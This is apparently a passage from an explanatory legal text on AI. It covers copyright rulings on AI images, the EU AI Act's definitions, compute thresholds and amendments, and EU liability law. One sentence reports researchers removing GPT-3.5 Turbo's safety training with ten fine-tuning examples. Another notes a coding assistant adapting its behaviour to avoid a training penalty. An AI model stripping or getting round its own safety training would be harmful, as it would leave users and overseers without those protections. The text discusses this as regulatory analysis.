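The Office prefers to compare prompting with commissioning a painting. A prompt, like a commission, leaves a gap between the request and the finished picture, but in the commission cases someone else was usually the author. *Thaler* rules out the machine as an author, so rejecting the user leaves most of the picture with no owner. The Office doesn't think the lack of an owner justifies finding an author, and many photographs of other people's paintings have no copyright for a similar reason. Both comparisons are disputed, and choosing between them requires a view on how much of a work a person has to shape to be its author.

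### Sketches, regions and newer tools

A user can also give the generator an image of their own. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses, gave the drawing to an image generator and asked for a photorealistic version. The Office registered the result because the outline, the position of the nose and mouth and the arrangement of the stems were still visible, and limited the registration to those features. It refused to register another picture, made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph, because the photograph was no longer clearly visible.

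Midjourney later added a tool that lets users select part of an image and regenerate only that part. In the company's demonstration, the user turns a meadow trail into a stream and leaves most of the scene unchanged. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that such tools can let people control where individual elements go, and decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough. Kashtanova had earlier obtained copyright in the text and arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not in its Midjourney images.

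Since early 2025, several image models have let users ask in plain English for a change to an existing picture. The government's lawyers mention these models in a footnote and say that Allen's case doesn't concern them. The comparison with dice fits these models poorly, because each version of a picture constrains the next. Someone who asks for thirty such changes may have determined much of the final picture, even if the system drew every line. The Office's conclusion allows for this possibility, because it is limited to the technology of the time.

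### The Chinese rulings

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, a dispute over an image that Li had made with Stable Diffusion and Liu had used online. Like American judges, the court started from the premise that only a human can be an author, and it held that Li was the author of the image. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court reasoned that the image was an "intellectual achievement" that reflected Li's personal expression because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and made later adjustments.

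Li's facts resemble Allen's, though Stable Diffusion offers more settings. The bigger difference is that the Beijing judges looked for the user's choices in the process and found plenty, whereas the Office looks for them in the picture and disregards the work it took to make it. *Li v. Liu* doesn't bind other Chinese courts, which have since ruled both ways. A court in Changshu protected a Midjourney picture of a heart-shaped balloon whose maker had revised his prompts and edited the result in Photoshop. In nearby Zhangjiagang, another court refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer couldn't reproduce the pictures or document how he had adjusted them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had decided *Li*, turned down a claimant who offered a later simulation of the process instead of the original records.

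Asking for records is sensible because they show what the user chose. Asking a claimant to reproduce the picture is a poor substitute. Pollock couldn't have repeated a painting, and anyone with a prompt and a seed can reproduce a picture even if they barely influenced it.

### Tool or something more

European lawyers often ask whether generative AI is a mere tool. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, says the debate about protecting AI output depends on the answer. In a Dutch essay, *De verboden metafoor* ("The Forbidden Metaphor"), Michiel Smit, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues that a trained model can work autonomously at the level of form, unlike a brush or an older drawing program. He means that the system's algorithms, and usually not the user, produce the creative form, and he expressly doesn't mean that the system thinks or is conscious. Some journal editors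 had asked him to avoid "autonomous" because it sounded too human, but he points out that the Dutch dictionary defines the usual replacement, "automatic", as working without human intervention.

Smit's description is accurate for a short prompt but less so for Kashtanova's roses, where she supplied the composition and the system supplied the shading. The same program can be a tool for one user and more than a tool for another, so a court can't classify the software once for every picture. The Office reached the same view in its report, and most EU member states seem to share it. In a 2024 survey, they agreed that AI output may qualify for copyright only if the human input into the creative process was significant.

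Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating them as the author. Under this rule, a judge would decide whether Allen or Midjourney had made the arrangements, and wouldn't need to decide how far Allen's prompts controlled his picture. When the Office surveyed foreign law in January 2025, no court had applied the rule to generative AI, and the British government had just begun a consultation that covered it.

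## A law written for finished products: the EU AI Act

The Copyright Office could look at Jason Allen's picture before deciding how much he had controlled it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on companies before they sell anything, so its drafters had to describe in advance what an AI system is, how it behaves and how people can control it.

The AI Act follows the method of EU safety law on products such as toys and lifts. A manufacturer designs a product for a stated purpose, checks it against the legal requirements (a *conformity assessment*) and puts it on the market. Under the Act, the company that does this with an AI system is the *provider*, and an organisation that uses the system is the *deployer*. The Act bans a few uses outright and puts most of its duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical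 device.

### From a list of techniques to "autonomy"

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 defined an AI system by how it was built. Software counted if its developers had used a technique from an annex, which listed three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. An engineer could easily check software against that list, but the third group was so wide that a trend line in a spreadsheet might have counted as AI, and many member states wanted a narrower definition.

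Parliament preferred wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose definition other governments also use. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the negotiators in Brussels adopted most of the new wording when they reached a deal a month later.

| | 2021 draft | OECD, November 2023 | Article 3(1) of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Developers used a listed technique | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
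| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Differs between systems | "Varying levels" |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | Differs between systems | The system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

Removing the word "human-defined" from the description of objectives made the definition more accurate. Developers choose the error that training reduces, but a trained model can behave as if it had aims that nobody wrote down. Cursor's coding assistant, for example, began asking clarifying questions to avoid the penalty for risky edits.

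### What falls inside the definition

Recital 12, which helps explain the Act but imposes no duties, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sets a very low threshold for this. A system qualifies if a person types in the input and the system produces an output that nobody has specified exactly. A pocket calculator would probably qualify. A system can be autonomous in this sense without choosing its own goals or working unsupervised, though many readers will assume otherwise.

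Adaptiveness is a system's ability to learn by itself and so change its behaviour while in use. The Commission treats this ability as optional because the Act uses the word "may". A chatbot whose weights stay fixed between releases therefore counts as an AI system. If the drafters had required adaptiveness, they would have exempted most of the products they were worried about.

That leaves "infers" to do most of the work. Engineers use *inference* for running a trained model on a new input. The Commission gives the word a wider meaning that takes in the building of the system, when developers use machine learning or encoded knowledge to derive the rules by which it will produce outputs. "Infers how to generate outputs" is thus mainly an awkward description of training. It does separate trained software from software whose rules people wrote by hand, but it also covers some hand-built systems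 that reason from experts' rules. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Software | AI system? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns from data |
| Early medical expert system | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules | No | It applies predefined rules and learns nothing from data |
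| Machine learning model that speeds up part of a physics-based weather simulation | No | It only makes an established method faster |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | No | A basic statistical rule does as well |

The exclusions are harder to defend than the rest. The Commission counts search among the logic-based techniques that make software AI, then excludes a chess program that works by searching. EU lawmakers added to the confusion with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and includes "search and optimisation" in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify products.

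The Commission also names linear and logistic regression as established methods that fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. A logistic regression is a small model with one weight for each input, and developers can train it with the same measure of error and the same steps as in the dog-and-cat example. Many spam filters and credit-scoring programs are logistic regressions. Read closely, the passage may exclude only systems that speed up some other calculation, but a bank's lawyer will be tempted to argue that it excludes credit scoring too.

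The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Most mistakes about the definition will do little harm, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A mistake about a credit-scoring system would matter, because the Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use.

### One system, one purpose

The 2021 draft sorted systems by *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends for them. This suits a program that reads X-rays but not a language model, which can summarise a contract, mark an essay or help a recruiter reject people, depending on what somebody types. Under the draft, the developer of such a model could have said that it intended none of these uses in particular. A small company that built a recruiting tool on the model would have had duties that only the developer had the information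 to fulfil.

Member states began discussing "general purpose AI systems" in late 2021. They agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wanted to extend some of the high-risk duties to these systems later. Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the final law added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities and kept the older rules that regulate systems by risk.

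All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though developers of open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that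 the Commission had first proposed 10²², but raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, didn't represent what the Act should cover. A model below the threshold can still qualify, and one above it can fall outside the definition. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

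The same guidelines move furthest from the idea of a finished product in their definition of a model's lifecycle. The European Commission treats a model as starting with the large pre-training run, and counts everything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as work on the same model. On this view, Olmo 3's base and reasoning versions would be one model. So would all the versions that Cursor puts into service every few hours, if Cursor were the provider of the underlying model. It is unclear where one model ends and another begins, and the Commission's answer is sensible because it stops a company from shedding its duties with each new version.

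### Data "free of errors"

The draft of Article 10 required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No developer of a large system could have complied. In 2021 the computer scientist Curtis Northcutt and colleagues checked ten widely used test sets, which researchers had relied on for years to compare models, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the figure was about 6%.

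The word "error" also fits some training data badly. A wrong diagnosis attached to an X-ray is plainly an error, but a misspelled message may be useful for training a chatbot, because its customers will misspell things too. Preference tuning needs bad answers as well as good ones, and the K2 Team deliberately included examples of endless repetition.

The final text requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. This fixes the worst of the problem, because a provider can argue that a few wrong labels are unavoidable, and quality is tied to what the system is for. But it leaves open how much effort a provider must make, and a company with a large budget can do more than a start-up. Lawmakers expected technical standards to settle such questions, but the standards are late.

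Article 10 also obliges providers to look for bias, which may mean handling sensitive information such as people's ethnicity or health. Only providers of high-risk systems used to have permission to do this, but the 2026 amendments extended it to other providers and to deployers. Anyone who relies on this permission must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. If they correct it by further training, though, they face the same problem as with erasure under the GDPR, and the amendments don't address it.

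### Human oversight

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The overseer should be able to notice when something is going wrong, avoid trusting the system too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

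The draft called for overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final version calls for a proper understanding of the relevant ones. No one could have met the draft's standard, because even a model's developers can't read from its weights why it produced a given output. But an overseer can know how often a system is wrong, and on which kinds of case, if the provider has measured it.

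Article 14 works best where a person handles one output at a time, such as a doctor looking at a scan. A recruiting system, by contrast, might rank 10,000 applications and show a recruiter the top 100. The recruiter can reject any of those, but the system has in effect already turned down the other 9,900, which would take about 500 hours to read at three minutes each. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system distinguish recommendations, which people evaluate, from decisions, which take effect automatically. By that distinction, the system's treatment of the 9,900 is much closer to a decision than to a recommendation.

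A useful form of oversight here would be to read a random sample of the rejected applications and compare. Article 14 allows this, and its requirement that oversight match the risk and level of autonomy could support it. But a careless inspector could also accept a screen with an "override" button.

### Systems that go on learning

The drafters knew that some systems might change after the sale, and they wrote two rules for high-risk systems that "continue to learn". One, in Article 15, deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Providers must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible.

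Suppose graduates of two colleges do a job equally well, but 80 of last year's 100 recruits came from the first. A model trained to predict whom the company hires will favour the first college. If the recruiter follows its advice, next year's records will again show about 80 recruits from there, and a model trained on those records will have the same preference.

The feedback loop in this example does not require the weights to change while the system is in use. It would work just as well if the company trained and tested a new version once a year and kept it fixed in between. It is unclear whether such a system "continues to learn" within the meaning of Article 15. On a narrow reading, the rule would apply to very few products and miss most feedback loops in practice. Article 10 partly addresses this gap by requiring providers to examine their data for bias, especially where earlier outputs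 influence later inputs.

Under Article 43, a provider must reassess a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*, roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. The general definition also excludes planned changes, so the meaning of "continue to learn" matters less here.

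A provider that trains a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, can describe in advance where the data will come from, which tests each version must pass and how far its error rate may move, but it can't describe the resulting weights. Cursor's engineers also couldn't have listed their assistant's unwanted behaviors in advance. (A coding assistant isn't normally high-risk, but a provider of recruiting software could use the same methods.) If inspectors accept a documented procedure with limits on performance, Article 43 can accommodate frequent training. If they want a list of the changes, a company would have to choose between fast updates and a lawful product. Either kind of plan helps only if someone notices when a version has gone outside it.

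### The compute threshold

A general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this when the model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, that is, additions and multiplications. Engineers call the total *training compute* and estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

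The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a training step. For each token, the computer uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the slopes takes about twice as many again, which makes four more. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens:

Llama 3.1 70B: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

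The smaller model is below the threshold and would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. The larger one crossed it after about 4 trillion, just over a quarter of the way through its training.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* explains that providers may instead estimate compute from their use of hardware. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for the 405B model. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. If the chips reached 35% of that on average, the sum is:

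31,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵

The two methods agree closely enough for a rule with a single line.

For models that use only some of their weights for each token, a design called *mixture of experts*, the formula should count only the weights used. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the figure for the largest Llama. DeepSeek-V3 generally did better than that Llama in DeepSeek's own tests.

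### Why the drafters chose compute, and what critics object to

Compute is practical for a regulator because developers can estimate it before training starts. They have to reserve the chips in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. The Act therefore requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission also says that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate, though it calls that number an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

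Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute is the best available first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine further. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Their positions are closer than they appear, because regulators can reasonably use compute to decide which developers to question first even if it measures danger poorly.

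Newer training methods have since made the measure a weaker guide to what a model can do. Meta's Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion weights, came out in December 2024. It was below the line, but Meta said that it performed about as well as the 405B model, which was above it. Most of the improvement came from training after the pre-training stage.

Reinforcement learning adds compute that the simple formula leaves out. The model has to generate every attempt before training can use it, at about two operations per weight per token. Suppose a developer takes a model like Llama 3.1 70B and has it make a billion attempts at various tasks, with 10,000 tokens in each:

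generating the attempts: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.4 × 10²⁴

training on them: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²⁴

With the 6.3 × 10²⁴ from pre-training, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the model crossed the threshold long after pre-training ended. The recitals count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total, so these operations presumably count too. But they may have improved the model only at, say, mathematics puzzles, which may add less risk per operation than other training.

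*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, has the opposite effect. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of output takes only 4.8 × 10²² operations, about a two-hundredth of the threshold, yet the model may acquire much of the larger one's ability. DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring the developer to count the original model's compute as well. This closes the loophole but goes too far, because a small model distilled from Llama 3.1 405B would then be presumed to rank with the most advanced models in the world. It is also hard to apply when a developer distils a competitor's product and does not know how much compute went into it.

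The measure leaves out computation at the time of use. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning performs 500 times as many operations as when it answers in 100 tokens, and it usually solves harder problems. The weights and the training compute are the same in both cases. The product's capability therefore depends partly on how much the customer is willing to spend on each question, which a count of training operations cannot include.

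The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, though the provider bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. But it has to find these dangerous models itself, whereas companies above the threshold must come forward.

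The threshold is also becoming outdated, because high-impact capabilities depend on the best models of the day, while 10²⁵ is a fixed number from 2023. Llama 3.1 405B is still above it, although it is no longer one of the most advanced models. The European Commission may change the number without new legislation and, according to its *General FAQ*, must do so when technology requires. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 51 or this power, and the FAQ still gave 10²⁵ in April 2026.

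### Changing somebody else's model

Many companies download a model and train it further. The Act doesn't settle when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the European Commission proposed a test in July 2025. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If it can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

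The Commission chose a fraction because the same extra data costs more compute on a bigger model. The formula shows what this amounts to. When the same weights are in training throughout, they cancel out:

(6 × weights × new tokens) ÷ (6 × weights × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

So the company becomes a provider if it has trained on at least a third as much text as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is 5 trillion tokens. The makers of Rufus-Air described a fine-tuning set of 44.5 billion tokens, which would be about 0.3% of the original training text. A company would need more than a hundred such sets to become a provider.

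The Commission accepts that few companies currently cross this line and calls the rule forward-looking. Companies that do must document only their own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk, in which case they also take on the duties for systemic-risk models. This spares thousands of small firms from describing training they had no part in.

The test is a weak measure of risk. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A change like that could matter far more to the public than training on 5 trillion tokens of legal documents. The Commission's underlying criterion is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission presents the one-third figure as only an indication. An official could therefore in principle pursue someone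 who had changed a model drastically with very little compute, but a company that had relied on the figure would have reason to feel misled.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU adopted its amendments on 8 July 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and certification bodies. The timetable is now as follows:

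| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
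| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruiting and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The rules on data, oversight and feedback loops do not apply yet, so the problems described above are still predictions. The rules for general-purpose models do apply, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, expects to keep relying mainly on technical talks with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail.

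Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks the EU has mostly given itself more time. She is largely right about the provisions examined here, since the amendments did not change the definition of an AI system, the standard for error-free data, the oversight rule or the rule on planned changes.

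The new ban is an exception, because it doesn't depend wholly on intended purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant for making such images, or by selling one without adequate safeguards when its training and capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. Lawmakers' examples of suitable measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. Such a rule suits a general-purpose image generator much better than one based only on what the provider intended.

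Elsewhere the amendments still treat AI systems as finished products. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. According to a recital, a provider that has lawfully sold one "individual unit" of a type and model may keep selling others without further duties as long as the design stays the same. This is easy to apply to a lift, but a cloud-based recruiting service has no units, and lawmakers didn't explain whether new weights in an unchanged architecture are a new design. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid improving its model, even when further training would make it fairer.

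## The product that keeps learning: European liability law

The AI Act puts duties on companies that sell AI systems, but anyone injured by such a system has to seek compensation under liability law. European lawmakers have debated for a decade whether that law still works for AI, often because a machine may keep learning after it is sold.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who turned to philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described machines whose rules "can be changed during the operation of the machine, by the machine itself". He reasoned roughly as follows:

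1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and had a choice.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator. The maker answers if the machine departs from the manual, and the operator answers for the rest.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so its maker can't predict what it will do.
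4. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so nobody can check it for errors.
5. The operator often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has better information.
6. Society won't give such machines up.
7. Some harmful actions therefore have nobody who can fairly answer for them.

In one of his examples, a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a valuable meeting. The manufacturer replies that the lifts had changed their own parameters since installation, so the company could neither predict nor prevent the delay. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

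### The steps, tested against practice

The step about learning in use is the part of Matthias's argument that has held up least well. Matthias thought that useful machines would have to give up the separation between training and operation, and that reinforcement learning removed it anyway. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but the K2 Team ran it before release, and even Cursor tests each new set of weights before putting it into service. Some products adapt on site, such as MVTec's factory software. But Matthias also gave the example of a program that detects lung cancer, and that example does not depend on learning after the sale.

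Where a product does learn in use, its maker still decides how. Suppose the lifts answer 5,000 calls a day and the software tries something new on 1% of them:

5,000 × 0.01 = 50 experiments a day

The manufacturer can't predict which 50 calls these will be, but it chose the 1% rate. It can also add a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to any call older than three minutes. Unless there is a breakdown, nobody will then wait half an hour, whatever the software has learned.

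The claim about unreadable weights has held up much better, and developers still have to rely on tests, which give them error rates. Matthias dismissed such rates in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. That is true, but no manufacturer has such a guarantee. No candle maker can predict which candle will explode, yet Matthias wrote in another footnote that the maker is responsible if one does.

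Matthias could answer that an exploding candle has a flaw, whereas a learning lift that makes a mistake is working as designed, since it learns by trial and error. I don't think this helps the manufacturer, because the manufacturer chose the design. Matthias partly conceded this, writing that a company might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

Makers can now supervise their products more closely, though he had worried that software agents would act where their makers couldn't observe them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can record its answers and withdraw a bad version, which a toaster manufacturer never could. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights.

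### Paying and being to blame

Philosophers disagree about how much of the gap is left. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be unethical. Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that such machines don't act alone, since people start, supervise and manage them, and that these people can answer for the results. John Danaher argued in 2016 that the gap is a lack of somebody to punish. People want to see someone blamed for a death, but the company that pays compensation may not deserve blame.

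The law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them. Under the German Civil Code, the owner of a pet dog that injures a child must compensate the child, however careful the owner was. The owner can't know what the dog is thinking, and the dog keeps learning. A similar rule would cover Matthias's robot dog. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because strict liability can secure compensation while leaving open whether anyone did wrong. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, so he no longer seems to treat it purely as a problem of prediction.

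### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted much the same argument in a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, that asked the Commission to propose legislation. The resolution argues that existing law would not be enough because robots with learning abilities would learn from their own experience and behave in unforeseeable ways. It defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. This definition is much stricter than the AI Act's, and few products could have met it.

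The resolution also misdescribed the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which members wanted to replace, as covering only manufacturing defects. The directive in fact covered any product that was less safe than people were entitled to expect, including a badly designed one. Members wanted a robot's trainer to bear more responsibility the longer the training had lasted, and they warned against confusing skills from training with skills from self-learning. In a neural network, both kinds of skill are changes to the same weights, so an engineer could separate them only by comparing the robot's current weights with a copy saved before the sale.

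The resolution listed six options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last and best known was that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" required to make good any damage they caused. The resolution stated that, for the time being, a human must be responsible. *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009), had moved in a similar direction. Its abstract proposes five criteria for a purely legal responsibility.

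A robot has no money of its own, so an injured person could have recovered only what the maker or owner had paid in. Another option would have let companies that contributed to a fund limit their own liability. Together, the two could have left victims worse off than under ordinary law. Robohub's *Law abiding robots*, a commentary on Parliament's plans, points to a different weakness, that the text focused on robots even though software makes them autonomous. It suggests that stricter liability for software might be necessary.

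Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against the proposal for electronic personality in March 2018 (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that more than 150 experts had signed it by mid-April. They said the proposal overvalued even the most advanced robots and rested on "a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning capacities" (quoted in *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, The Irish Times).

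That was a fair criticism, given the robots on sale in 2018. The letter's legal arguments are uneven. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints the letter in translation. The signatories objected that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, but lawmakers can create a legal person without those rights, as they did with companies. They were right that a company always has people behind it to represent it and a robot doesn't. They were too optimistic in rejecting the idea that nobody could prove liability for damage by such robots, since EU lawmakers later decided that people injured by complex software need help with proof.

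The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared it unnecessary.

### The new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and keeps its basic rule that a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if it did nothing wrong. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by then. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

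The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely professional, and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves, so the executive on the 34th floor would get no compensation under it, regardless of how the lifts had learned. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

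Lawmakers settled an old doubt by stating that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that AI providers are manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the content of an e-book. A chatbot that tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine falls awkwardly between the two, because the software produced the information, and national courts will have to decide where it belongs. (Courts have so far dealt with wrong answers from chatbots under other rules.)

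Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it had put the product into circulation. Article 11 of the new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, even if it never sends one.

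Article 7 lists nine circumstances that judges must consider in deciding whether a product is defective. One is the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale. The Commission's 2022 draft, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces, mentioned only an ability to continue to learn. The added words appear to cover products that change only when their makers update them, which describes most AI products. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. EU lawmakers therefore treat unpredictability, which Matthias had considered a reason to excuse the manufacturer, as a feature of the product for which the manufacturer is responsible.

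Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals name machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions. The presumption about safety rules will probably matter less for AI at first, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

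### One lawnmower, two accidents

Suppose a family buys a robot lawnmower in March 2027. It has a camera and a neural network that recognises people and stops the blades. In June 2028 the mower injures a child's foot.

In the first version of the story, the manufacturer had sent out new weights a month before the accident. It had compared them with the old ones on 100,000 pictures of people:

| | Old weights missed | New weights missed |
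|---|---|---|
| 90,000 pictures of adults | 90 (0.1%) | 18 (0.02%) |
| 10,000 pictures of children | 10 (0.1%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| All pictures | 100 | 48 |

The update cut total misses by about half but tripled the misses of children. The company can argue that the update made the mower safer overall, but the test is the safety the public is entitled to expect in foreseeable use, which includes use in gardens where children play. The company also cannot argue that the mower was safe when the family bought it, because its own update introduced the defect.

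The family can ask for the test results. If the mower saved the picture from its camera, an expert can run that picture through both sets of weights and find out whether the old ones would have stopped the blades. If there is no picture, the rates give an estimate. Provided the new weights miss all the children that the old ones missed, and others besides, the chance that the update made the difference is:

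(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 67%

A judge could well call that likely.

In the second version, the weights haven't changed since the sale. The defence about later defects fails here too, because any fault in the weights in 2028 was already there in 2027. But proof is harder because there is no earlier version to compare. The family has to show that a mower that fails to detect one child in a thousand is less safe than people may expect, and the company may answer that its mower does as well as any other on sale. If the mower drove over a child in plain view on a sunny day, the family can rely on the rule on obvious malfunction. Otherwise they will probably need the rule on technical complexity. The release of a better version after the accident would not by itself prove that theirs was defective.

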